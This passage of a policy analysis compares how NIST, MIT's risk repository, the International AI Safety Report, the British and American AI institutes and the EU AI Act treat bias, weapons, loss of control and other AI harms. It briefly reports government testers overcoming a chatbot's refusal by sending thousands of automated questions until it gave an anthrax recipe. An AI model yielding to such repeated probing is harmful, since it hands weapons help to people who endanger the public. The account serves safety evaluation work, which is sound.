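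For weapons, NIST suggests involving national security professionals and writing a test plan before developing a highly capable model. For bias, it suggests comparing how a system treats different groups, using measures such as demographic parity (the system selects the same share of each group) and equal opportunity (it selects the same share of the qualified people in each group). Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for a job, 40 of the women and 60 of the men are qualified, and a hiring filter passes exactly those people. The filter satisfies equal opportunity because it passes every qualified applicant, but it fails demographic parity because it passes 40% of the women and 60% of the men. NIST lists both measures and leaves the choice to the organisation using them.

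It also suggests a test called "Bias Benchmark Questions", which is apparently the BBQ test from Ren and colleagues' study. It does not specify whether this is the version on which more capable models score better.

It is also hard to decide what counts as harm from bias. NIST notes that people disagree about the right baseline for comparing groups, so its examples are cases in which someone ends up worse off than they would have been without an AI system. A hiring filter that marks down women, but less severely than the recruiters it replaced, would not be such a case, though the women it rejected would still have a reasonable complaint.

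Two harms can appear in the same list and still get quite different treatment. Some of the strongest measures in NIST's Profile are for severe or urgent risks. NIST suggests a plan to halt development or deployment of a system that poses an unacceptable risk, and it tags this action for weapons, information security and information integrity but not for bias. It also suggests protecting whistleblowers who report a danger to public safety, and tags that action for weapons and dangerous content. Nothing in the Profile is compulsory, so an organisation could still decide that a discriminatory model was unacceptable and withdraw it.

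### The order to revise the framework

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published that July, recommended that NIST revise its risk framework "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". The recommendation appears under a heading about free speech and American values, next to a demand that AI bought by the federal government reflect truth rather than "social engineering agendas".

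*Trump's Plan for AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), points out that the 2023 framework doesn't specifically mention misinformation or disinformation, so part of the instruction gave NIST little to change. The Profile discusses both at length, but the White House named only the framework. If NIST applied the same instruction to the Profile, the entry on information integrity would lose much of its content. That entry is the clearest place to list a harm such as a cloned voice that misleads voters.

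How much of the material on bias NIST would remove depends on how it reads the instruction. On a narrow reading, it would cut passages such as the one asking for teams that reflect "demographic diversity" but keep the advice on testing for discrimination, while a wide reading might remove fairness altogether. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) objected that AI bias is proven and measurable.

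NIST had not replaced its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) by August 2026. Its website still carried the original text, under a notice that a revised version was in progress. The notice repeated the White House's list of things to remove but gave no new wording. The 2023 summary below it still said that AI can amplify inequitable outcomes and harm the planet.

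FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST removed "Safety" from the name of its consortium of companies and universities, as the government had already done with the institute NIST houses. But one of the consortium's six new task groups covers bias and limitations of generative tools, which is one sign that work on bias will continue. Another covers chemical and biological security. FedScoop also notes that the consortium had published little about its earlier work, so a task group may accomplish little.

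### MIT's catalogue of other people's catalogues

NIST wrote its list with the help of a public working group, while the MIT team compiled its repository from existing lists. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, 2026) describes a database of 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks and taxonomies. The team extracts the risks from each document and classifies them by cause and by domain. An early version had just over 700 risks, according to OODA Loop's *MIT releases comprehensive database of AI risks*. Version 4 added nine frameworks and about 200 categories of risk, according to MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (December 2025).

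The causal taxonomy classifies harms by whether a human or an AI system causes them, whether they are intentional, and whether they occur before or after deployment. The hiring filter, the self-harm chatbot and the faulty controller would all be classed as unintentional harms caused by AI after deployment. The cloned voice and the attack on the water utility would be classed as intentional harms caused by humans, also after deployment. As in the earlier sorting by cause, both groups mix sociotechnical harms with threats to public safety.

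The AI system that escapes human control is harder to classify. It might escape during testing, before deployment. The taxonomy also records intent separately from who caused the harm, so whoever classifies the event has to decide whether the system meant to escape. Someone who thinks software has no intentions would answer differently from someone who thinks it pursues goals.

The domain taxonomy has seven parts:

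- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human-computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harms
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

Slattery describes these domains as sorting risks by their effects, but "malicious actors and misuse" refers to a cause. As a result, threats to infrastructure are split across domains. A deliberate attack on a water utility goes under misuse, while a blackout from a faulty controller goes under system safety. A power company looking for every risk to the grid would have to search several domains, while someone worried about discrimination could start with one.

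ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* reports that the frameworks in the repository's 2024 version attributed 51% of risks to AI systems and 34% to humans, and placed 65% after deployment and 10% before it. System safety and socioeconomic and environmental harms were among the domains the frameworks covered most often. So neither group of harm was neglected across the 2024 documents as a whole, though individual authors may have neglected one. The repository has more than doubled in size since, so the percentages may have shifted.

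The figures show what people have written about, not how often harm occurs. If one framework divides discrimination into ten types and another has a single entry for loss of control, the database gains ten discrimination risks and one loss-of-control risk. Counting frameworks instead of entries corrects for this, but authors copy from earlier lists, so a harm may appear in 50 frameworks because of one influential paper.

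Newer additions to the MIT AI Risk Repository make it more useful for comparing the risks people discuss with what has been done about them. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) extends the coding of risks to more than 1,000 governance documents, and *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* presents a tool that displays risks, recorded incidents and governance documents side by side. A domain with many incidents and few laws would be worth investigating. Many laws and few incidents could mean that lawmakers had overreacted, or that they had acted in time.

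### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit mandated the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs it. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a representative to its advisory panel, but the independent experts who wrote it had full discretion over the content. The report reviews scientific evidence, so its scope affects which evidence reaches governments under the heading of AI safety.

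The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report listed bias under malfunctions, as Dobbe's summary showed. The 2026 edition, published on 3 February, concentrates on "emerging risks" from general-purpose AI (models that can perform many kinds of task), according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*.

The emerging risks in the International AI Safety Report include both groups of harm. Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* highlights biological weapons, cyberattacks and deepfakes, and deepfakes are largely a sociotechnical harm. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* describes the report's findings on work and people's judgement. Early indications are that total employment may not fall but that demand for entry-level jobs in creative professions is declining. Initial findings also suggest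 that dependence on AI tools weakens critical thinking and encourages automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny. NIST also lists automation bias, under human-AI configuration.

Emphasizing emerging risks puts older problems at a disadvantage. Biased hiring software was familiar well before the current models, so a report about emerging risks has less reason to discuss it than a report about malfunctions does. NIST's rule instead excludes harms that are too new to have left much evidence. Neither rule mentions sociotechnical harms or public safety, but in practice each makes it easier to leave out one of the six test harms.

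The limit to general-purpose AI applies to both groups of harm. It excludes a program that only sorts CVs and a conventional controller that only balances an electricity grid. If an employer asks a general chatbot to rank the CVs, or a utility connects one to its grid controls, the same harm comes within scope. The Profile is similarly limited to generative AI, although NIST's 2023 framework applies to all kinds of AI systems.

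### Coverage of the six test harms

The table shows the closest entry for each harm. The entries in the MIT column are based on the domain definitions, and a coder might reasonably choose differently in some cases.

| Test harm | NIST's Profile | MIT repository | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring filter that marks down women | Harmful bias, if the filter uses generative AI | Discrimination and toxicity | Bias, under malfunctions in the 2025 edition |
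| Chatbot that encourages self-harm | Dangerous content; human-AI configuration | Human-computer interaction | Partly, through dependence on AI tools (2026) |
| Cloned voice used to mislead voters | Information integrity | Malicious actors and misuse | Deepfakes (2026) |
| Faulty controller that blacks out a city | Only in the definition of an incident | AI system safety | Reliability failures (2026), if the controller uses general-purpose AI |
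| Model that helps attack a water utility | Information security | Malicious actors and misuse | Cyberattacks (2026) |
| AI system that escapes human control | Not covered | AI system safety | Loss of control, under malfunctions in the 2025 edition |

The repository, which combines 74 other lists, covers all six. It is broad because it collects what other people consider risks, so it cannot show whether they are right.

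### What people can do with a catalogue

Businesses seem to value the shared vocabulary of NIST's AI risk management framework most. In February 2026 the American Bankers Association, the Business Software Alliance and seven other associations wrote to the Commerce Department, which oversees NIST, about the framework's coming revision. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026) reports that they praised the framework for giving everyone a "common language" and asked officials to preserve its core structure and functions, saying that companies had invested heavily in putting it into practice. A bank that has built its procedures around NIST's terms can use them to discuss both a biased loan model and a security flaw with the same software supplier.

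An organisation can also go through a common list line by line to find risks that nobody has been assigned to watch. MIT's Neil Thompson told ITPro that the team wanted to notice when everyone focused on one type of risk while overlooking others "of similar importance". The repository can show which risks are being overlooked, but judging whether they are of similar importance requires comparing unlike harms, the same difficulty as in the Safe Scenario.

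NIST gives no figures for the likelihood or severity of any of the twelve risks. It advises organisations to set their own tolerances and to spend according to severity and likelihood. A recruitment firm and a chemicals company could both follow this advice and arrive at opposite priorities. That is sensible for firms with different products, but less helpful to a government deciding how many inspectors to hire for each risk.

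The catalogues also leave open who has to act or pay, which makes it much easier to agree on a long list of harms. NIST labels groups of actions with tasks such as "AI Deployment" or "Governance and Oversight", but these describe jobs within a project and create no legal duty. A cause marked "AI" in the MIT repository does not identify the developer, employer or public body that should have prevented the harm. The International AI Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations, as Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes.

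## How the British and American AI safety institutes narrowed their work

A government institute has to choose which of the many possible harms its staff will test for. Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, and by June 2025 both had dropped "safety" from their names. The British case shows more clearly what was lost when the work narrowed, because that institute had already published tests for discrimination.

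### What the British institute set out to cover

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) defined AI safety as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI, including physical, psychological, social and economic harms. This definition is nearly as broad as Harding and Kirk-Giannini's. The institute's early tests were to cover four areas: AI's potential to help people who want to do harm, societal impacts, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. Societal impacts included biased outputs, systemic discrimination, privacy harms, manipulation and effects on democracy. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the government promised that the institute would explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI.

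The founding document set other limits. The institute was not a regulator, could not block a release and would not certify any system as safe. It would look at the most advanced models, and at specialised systems only if they had a high potential for harm, which might have excluded an ordinary program for sorting CVs.

The UK government's *Frontier AI*, the discussion paper for the 2023 summit, treated bias as both a technical and a social problem. It explained that deleting race and gender from training data generally fails to remove bias, because a model can infer both from names, locations and other details. It also described discrimination as "a kind of alignment problem", since the system behaves in ways its developers did not intend. That description groups biased hiring with loss of control, but it fits badly when a hiring filter copies an employer's past choices, as its developers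 asked it to. The paper stated that it did not represent government policy.

The summit itself had a narrower scope. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction issued ahead of the event, gave a similarly broad definition of safety but named two subjects for the meeting, misuse and loss of control. It left misinformation, bias and mass automation to existing work in the UK and in international bodies such as the OECD and the Council of Europe. Societal risks still got a roundtable, and participants considered them "an existential threat to democracy", according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023). In 2025, ministers again argued that bias matters but that others are dealing with it.

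The institute tested for bias in its first months. It had two dozen researchers by February 2024 and published summaries of two bias studies (AI Safety Institute, 2024). In one, staff repeated an earlier experiment on image generators with a larger set of newer models. Image quality had improved, but the stereotypes remained. When asked for "a poor white person", some models still produced mostly non-white faces.

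In the other study, which was new, staff invented profiles of teenagers with different interests and personalities, then asked a language model, in the role of a friend, to recommend a career. They changed the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations and compared the answers. For a teenager who liked French and history and had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4% of the time. With less affluent parents, the figures were 13% and 74%. The staff chose careers because the advice could plausibly affect what someone earns, which makes biased advice an allocative harm in Shelby and colleagues' terms. They published figures for only this example, which shows that a model can steer people by class but not how often models do so.

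In the same document, the institute announced that its next societal studies would focus on psychological effects and on what people come to believe. It was already moving away from work on bias a year before the government changed the institute's name.

### The change of name in Britain

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government elected the previous July, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. One of the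 team's first subjects was the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse.

The government also presented the change as a way to raise public confidence in AI and so speed up its adoption. On the same day it announced an agreement with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests, to look for uses of AI in public services.

In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle gave two further reasons. He thought the new name matched what most people would expect such an institute to do, though he cited no survey. He also said that its staff were scientists, not politicians, and were not "deciding what counts as bias or discrimination".

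This objection is partly right, because measures of fairness can conflict, as the two in NIST's Profile do, and choosing between them is a political act. But the career-advice test did not require that choice. It measured how much the recommendation changed when the parents' jobs changed, and a minister or a court could then decide whether the difference was acceptable. Weapons tests also require a judgement about how much help from a model is too much, and that has not been treated as a reason to stop running them.

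Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. Neither claim fits the founding document, which made societal impacts one of four priorities. Both fit the institute's practice somewhat better, since its 2024 plans for testing misuse singled out cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons as risks of large-scale harm.

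### What the British institute studies now

Most of the social research continued, some of it under new names. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published after the renaming, lists six risk domains: cyber misuse, dual-use science (research that could also help someone make weapons), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. The last two are largely about sociotechnical harm. The societal resilience work was new in 2025.

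| Subject | Before the renaming | After the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Two published studies | No domain of its own |
| Privacy harms | Planned evaluations | No domain of its own |
| Manipulation and persuasion | Planned evaluations | Human influence domain |
| Psychological harm | Planned evaluations | Studies of emotional bonds with chatbots |
| Trust in information | Planned evaluations | Monitoring of AI-generated content |
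| Crime | Part of the work on misuse | Criminal misuse team |
| Reliance on AI in critical infrastructure | No separate priority | Priority for the societal resilience team |

The AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted* gives the societal resilience team four priorities: over-reliance on AI for critical decisions such as running energy grids, emotional dependence, fraud and crime, and instability in financial markets. It also mentions chatbots that have influenced young people towards self-harm. An institute job advert for a "Societal Impacts team" lists crime, trust in information, psychological wellbeing and social engineering (tricking people into giving away access or information), but not bias. In April 2026 the institute published work on reducing sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, and its home page features a large study of how chatbots persuade people.

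Career advice is still on the agenda. The human influence researchers plan to study whether people who take a chatbot's advice about their health, relationships or careers end up better or worse off. Such a study could find that the advice helps people on average without testing whether it steers the children of poorer parents towards different careers.

Five of the six test harms are still within scope. Cyber misuse covers the attack on the water utility, and autonomous systems covers the AI that escapes control. The societal resilience team could cover the blackout and the self-harm chatbot, and either that team or the human influence researchers could cover the cloned voice. Only the hiring filter doesn't clearly fit anywhere, although the resilience team says it is interested in AI's use in education, healthcare and justice, where bias could come up.

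The institute's new name is therefore a poor guide to which subjects it still covers. It kept emotional dependence on companion apps, which is hardly a national security threat, but dropped discrimination in access to work. Severity does not explain this choice well either, since both harms usually affect people one at a time. The two subjects the government named as out of scope, bias and free speech, were both hotly disputed in American politics, and Kyle spoke less than a month after President Trump returned to office. A political motive is therefore plausible, though nothing in Kyle's statements confirms it.

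### The American institute

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, covered civil rights, privacy, consumers and workers as well as safety and security. It divided these subjects among federal agencies. Developers of the most powerful models had to report their safety test results to the Commerce Department, while the attorney general was to coordinate enforcement of civil rights law in cases involving AI. The Commerce Department then created the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST to carry out some of its duties under the order.

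In its May 2024 vision document, the American institute set out to advance the science of AI safety, spread good safety practices and support other institutions working on the problem. These goals concern method and would suit an institute with a narrow scope almost as well as one with a broad scope. That August it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release.

President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In June his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as cover for censorship and regulation. He told the centre to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and on foreign adversaries' AI systems.

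CAISI, however, did test models for political bias, which Kyle had said was not the British institute's job. The White House's AI Action Plan, which recommended the cuts to NIST's risk framework, also recommended that CAISI test Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points. CAISI included such a test when it evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek later that year.

In 2026 CAISI expanded its testing. TechTarget's *News brief* reports that it will evaluate frontier models from Google, Microsoft and xAI for cybersecurity threats before their public release, partly in classified settings. The administration had earlier eliminated AI security reviews. TechTarget attributes the reversal to Anthropic's decision that its Claude Mythos model was too dangerous to release because it could find software vulnerabilities. Any improvements that result from the tests are voluntary,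 and the standards CAISI will apply remain unclear.

Renaming the American institute probably ended less bias testing than renaming the British one, because the executive order had given most civil rights work to other agencies. Those agencies lost more when Trump revoked the order than when Lutnick renamed the institute.

### Staff and money

The British institute has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year, according to the AI Security Institute's *About* page. Mint's *AI oversight* and a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express both put the American centre's budget at $10 million a year. At the exchange rate used in the New York Times report, the British budget is about $88 million, nearly nine times as much.

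According to the same report, British staff below the senior leadership can earn up to about $195,000. If CAISI spent its whole $10 million on salaries at that rate, it could pay about 51 people. This estimate excludes staff on loan from other agencies.

The gap is likely to widen. In October 2026 the British government promised its institute an additional £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the technology trade association techUK, puts AI security funding in the same package at more than £415 million, including £165 million for protection against biological threats. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) also reports £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents.

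Some money went to social questions. techUK lists £23 million for an AI Economics Institute, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises £10 million a year for research into how AI will reshape jobs. None of the items in techUK's highlights is for testing AI systems for discrimination.

### The case for narrowing

Testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon requires knowledge that states keep secret. The UK government made this point when it founded the institute, and argued that only governments can run evaluations on national security. The New York Times reporter watched four of the institute's experts try to get instructions for making anthrax out of a chatbot. The chatbot refused at first, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of questions until it produced a list of equipment and a recipe. Such a test also needs someone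 who knows whether the recipe would work. Testing a released chatbot for sexism requires no security clearance, so a university can do it.

This is a good reason to put weapons first, but a weaker one to drop work on bias altogether, because the institute also sees models before their release, which few universities do. If a model gives worse advice to poorer teenagers, its developer can fix the problem more easily before millions of people use it. Repeating the career-advice test on each new model would probably cost little compared with the rest of the institute's work.

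A clear task can also make a small organisation better at its job. In April 2026 the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Claude Mythos for safety testing, and it published findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Companies might be slower to hand over models to an institute known for commenting on every dispute about AI. But the institute's work is already broader than this argument would justify. Its researchers now study computer intrusions, financial crashes and lonely people's attachment to chatbots, so a few bias tests would not have made its purpose much less clear.

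Political survival is another consideration, because an institute that works on contested subjects may not outlast the government that set it up. The American evidence fits this fairly well. Trump revoked Biden's executive order but kept the institute, with a new name and without the parts of its mission that his officials disliked. The British evidence fits less well, because Rishi Sunak's Conservative government created the institute with a broad remit, which it kept after Labour won the July 2024 election. Kyle renamed it seven months later. Andy Burnham is now the third prime minister it has worked under. Its directors wrote to him on 29 November 2026 (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*), and his office published the letter the next day.

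We can't tell from two institutes what would have happened to a broad one under Trump. CAISI survived but didn't get much money. Its position seems to have improved because a frightening model appeared, and that might have saved an AI Safety Institute too.

Surviving as a security body may create other problems. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects governments to take control of frontier AI on security grounds whether or not people support it, and worries that power will collect in intelligence agencies and among political appointees. He favours sharing that power with civilian agencies, legislators and outside organisations. The British institute is in a civilian department, which is in its favour, but it keeps much of its research private. Kyle told the Munich conference that Britain would share with allies the results of its tests on models from around the world, but could not discuss them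 publicly.

### Harms without an examiner

Objections came quickly. A critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* was "deeply concerned" that the government had cut bias from the institute's scope, and warned that this left unaddressed a whole range of harms that ministers had promised the institute would tackle. UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025) reports a backlash from Full Fact, a fact-checking organisation.

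The first of these complaints is right about bias but otherwise overstated, given how much social research survived. Britain lost an unusual combination of access to unreleased models, technical staff and an instruction to look for discrimination. Without all three, a bias that could have been measured in advance may go unnoticed until an applicant complains, and most rejected applicants never learn how a computer ranked them.

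The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the power of technology companies, worries instead that a security institute might do security badly. Khlaaf (2025), in *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, welcomed the prospect of the renamed body examining the risks of using frontier models in defence. But she warned against superficial checks "under the banner of security" that would clear these systems before they were ready. She wanted independent evaluation, insulated from industry partnerships, that met the standards of safety-critical engineering.

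Khlaaf and Myers West make the argument behind this in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, a longer paper about military AI in the United States. They start from the question of how safe is safe enough. Safety engineers answer with a risk threshold, a level of danger above which someone has to act. For nuclear power, the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper bound of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, close to the everyday risks people normally accept. That would mean 7,000 deaths a year in a country of 70 million, and Starr wanted designers to aim at least a thousand times lower.

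Starr also thought that experts should measure risks and democratic institutions should decide which ones to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and their allies have taken over that decision. They say these groups invoke an arms race with China and speculative existential risks to justify putting AI into defence and infrastructure before it meets the thresholds that apply to other technology there. Terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" are still used, but with looser meanings, so a system can appear to have passed a test when nobody set one.

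The mechanism is believable, and the warning about industry ties applies to Britain. The institute relies on companies for access, has no regulatory power and isn't told how they train their top models. A company could easily present a round of government testing as proof that its model is safe, even though the institute has never declared a model safe.

The criticism that a security framing discards established methods applies less to the British institute. Its research agenda draws on techniques from nuclear power and aviation, including fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Khlaaf and Myers West could rightly reply that these methods are no use without an agreed threshold, but the institute also lacked one when it was called the Safety Institute. Setting a threshold requires powers and political decisions, so a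 broader list of harms would not have produced one.

Starr's division of labour also counts against Kyle's argument. If scientists should measure and politicians should decide, the institute has a reason to keep measuring bias and publishing the results.

### Who examines bias now

Ten days after the renaming, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee to explain which programmes now covered bias. His department was addressing it through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports people developing ways to reduce discrimination by AI systems, and through its work on AI assurance, meaning methods for checking that a system can be trusted. Neither involves inspecting companies, and a company can ignore both without breaking any rule.

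Regulators that existed long before the institute hold the enforcement powers. The Equality and Human Rights Commission can investigate an employer it suspects of unlawful discrimination and issue a formal notice requiring a plan to put things right. The data protection regulator can demand information and impose large fines for unfair uses of personal data. In November 2024 it reported on audits of companies that sell AI recruitment tools, and found that some tools guessed applicants' gender and ethnicity from their names. These audits were close to a technical examination of the hiring filter, although they focused on personal data and looked at products already on the market.

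In the United States, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission can investigate complaints about a hiring filter, demand documents and take private employers to court. Federal law prohibits intentional discrimination and also "disparate impact", which occurs when a rule that looks neutral shuts out one group without a good business reason. Disparate impact is the more useful idea for software because a filter can shut out a group without anyone intending it. In April 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcement against disparate impact. The order did not change the statute, so a rejected applicant can still sue, but may have to do so without the commission's help and with little information about how the filter works. The NIST consortium's task group on bias can write guidance but cannot compel anyone to follow it.

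The bodies with legal powers over discrimination therefore tend to encounter an AI system after an employer has started using it. The two institutes that can examine models before release are no longer responsible for checking them for discrimination.

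## The EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act covers both groups of harm. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies to anyone who sells AI systems in the EU, including companies based elsewhere. Its first article, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), states the purpose of protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy, the rule of law and the environment. An introductory recital in the text published by the Council of the EU (2024) lists physical, psychological, societal and economic harm, nearly the same list as in the British institute's founding document. The Act also defines risk as safety engineers do, as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

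The main gap in this coverage is in public safety. The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover the defence systems that worry Khlaaf and Myers West.

### One law with several sets of duties

According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the Act regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. A system is a product with a use, such as a program that ranks job applicants. It runs on a model, which may also be used in many other products.

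| Class | Examples | Main duty | Maximum fine for a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Social scoring, emotion recognition at work | Do not sell or use | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| High-risk systems | Hiring filters, credit scoring, some grid software | Assess risks, keep records, provide human oversight | €15 million or 3% |
| Systems with transparency duties | Chatbots, deepfakes | Tell people that they are dealing with AI | €15 million or 3% |
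| General-purpose models with systemic risk | The most advanced language models | Assess and reduce large-scale risks | €15 million or 3% |

The highest fines are for banned practices that do mainly sociotechnical harm. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* lists several, including manipulative techniques and the untargeted scraping of facial images. A company could face a larger fine for using AI to infer its employees' emotions than for failing to check whether its model helps with biological weapons. The bans can be this strict because each covers a fairly specific practice, whereas a ban on models with any dangerous knowledge would cover most useful models.

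Most of the Act's duties for AI systems apply to the high-risk class. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its use is listed in Annex III. The annex covers sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and insurance, policing, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Makers of hiring software and makers of power grid software therefore share the same duties. They must manage risks throughout the product's life, check their data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible.

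However, the Act exempts critical infrastructure from two of its requirements for high-risk systems. The first is that public authorities must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, as must companies that use one to judge creditworthiness or price insurance, according to a legal commentary titled *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. The second is that people have a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that significantly affects them. These exemptions make sense because a blackout does not involve a decision about a particular applicant who could ask for reasons.

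### What counts as a serious incident

The Act's definitions, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, treat an incident or malfunction of an AI system as serious if it leads directly or indirectly to any one of these outcomes:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
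- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition of a serious incident sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial loss. Harm to health, property or the environment must be serious, and disruption of infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible, but the entry on fundamental rights has no such qualifier. Read literally, the definition covers a hiring filter that unlawfully denies one woman an interview, but it might not cover a blackout that engineers reverse within a day unless the blackout also kills someone or does serious damage.

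The European Commission's draft guidance (2025) also counts indirect causes. It treats a malfunction as a cause if the harm would probably not have happened without it, and it includes secondary effects. A hiring filter can therefore cause an incident even when a recruiter reads its ranking and makes the final decision.

Providers (the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name) normally have 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it. They have 10 days if someone has died and two if infrastructure has been disrupted. The two-day limit also applies to a "widespread infringement", which can mean a breach of people's legal protections that harms their collective interests in several EU countries. A biased hiring filter sold across Europe could therefore have the same reporting deadline as a broken power grid. This partly solves the problem that severity thresholds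 can miss harms that are small for each person but large in total.

The Act's reporting duty is narrower than its definition of a serious incident. The duty covers only high-risk systems and general-purpose models with systemic risk, so the maker of an ordinary low-risk product need not report a serious incident.

### Systemic risk

Systemic risk in the Act is a legal term for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models. It is different from systemic harm, the slow damage to groups and institutions that worries many social researchers. A risk has to meet three conditions:

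- It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced ones.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale through the products that others build on the model.

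The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The Commission can also designate models below this threshold.

The definition includes fundamental rights, but its first condition, that a risk be specific to the most advanced capabilities, makes it hard for discrimination to qualify. In the British career-advice test, for example, a model steered poorer teenagers away from diplomacy. A popular chatbot with this bias could affect millions of people and pass the bias on to other products. But a company could argue that the risk doesn't meet the first condition, because the British staff found the bias in a model from 2024 or earlier and much simpler software has discriminated for decades.

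Ren and colleagues found that several bias scores were only weakly linked to general capability, which made those tests useful as separate measures of safety. Under the Act, however, a harm that barely changes with capability looks less like a systemic risk. This may be reasonable for a chapter about frontier models, but a weak link to capability doesn't show that the harm is small.

### The Safety and Security chapter

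The code of practice for general-purpose models describes in detail one way to meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must comply with the Act by other means. Its third chapter, the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), applies only to models with systemic risk.

As CSET explains, signatories to the code must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The code defines manipulation as distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. This is the most sociotechnical of the four risks. It could include using a cloned voice to mislead voters, if the campaign were large enough, but one person's unhealthy attachment to a chatbot fits the definition less well.

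Signatories also have to look for other systemic risks, starting with a list of risks that the model might pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. According to *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) by ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, the examples include major accidents, threats to critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, discrimination, harm to privacy, and sexual images made without consent.

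Under the code, the signatory then considers each risk's characteristics and sources. It applies the Act's three conditions and considers how fast the harm could spread, whether it could be reversed and whether a few people could cause a great deal of it. Risks that qualify go through the same process as the four that signatories must assess. The signatory writes scenarios of how the harm could occur, estimates its likelihood and severity, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the signatory adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

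So a signatory has to consider discrimination, but can conclude without a full assessment that its model poses no systemic risk of it. With cyber offence, it has to assess the risk in full before it can decide that its model is too weak to help a hacker.

### How discrimination left the required list

The Commission appointed independent experts to write the code, and about a thousand companies, academics and civil-society groups took part. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, led one of the three working groups on systemic risk.

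The first draft, from November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among its main systemic risks, along with weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and manipulation. The second draft, a month later, kept discrimination on the list. In March 2025 the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) cut the required list to the current four risks and moved discrimination to a list of additional risks for companies to consider.

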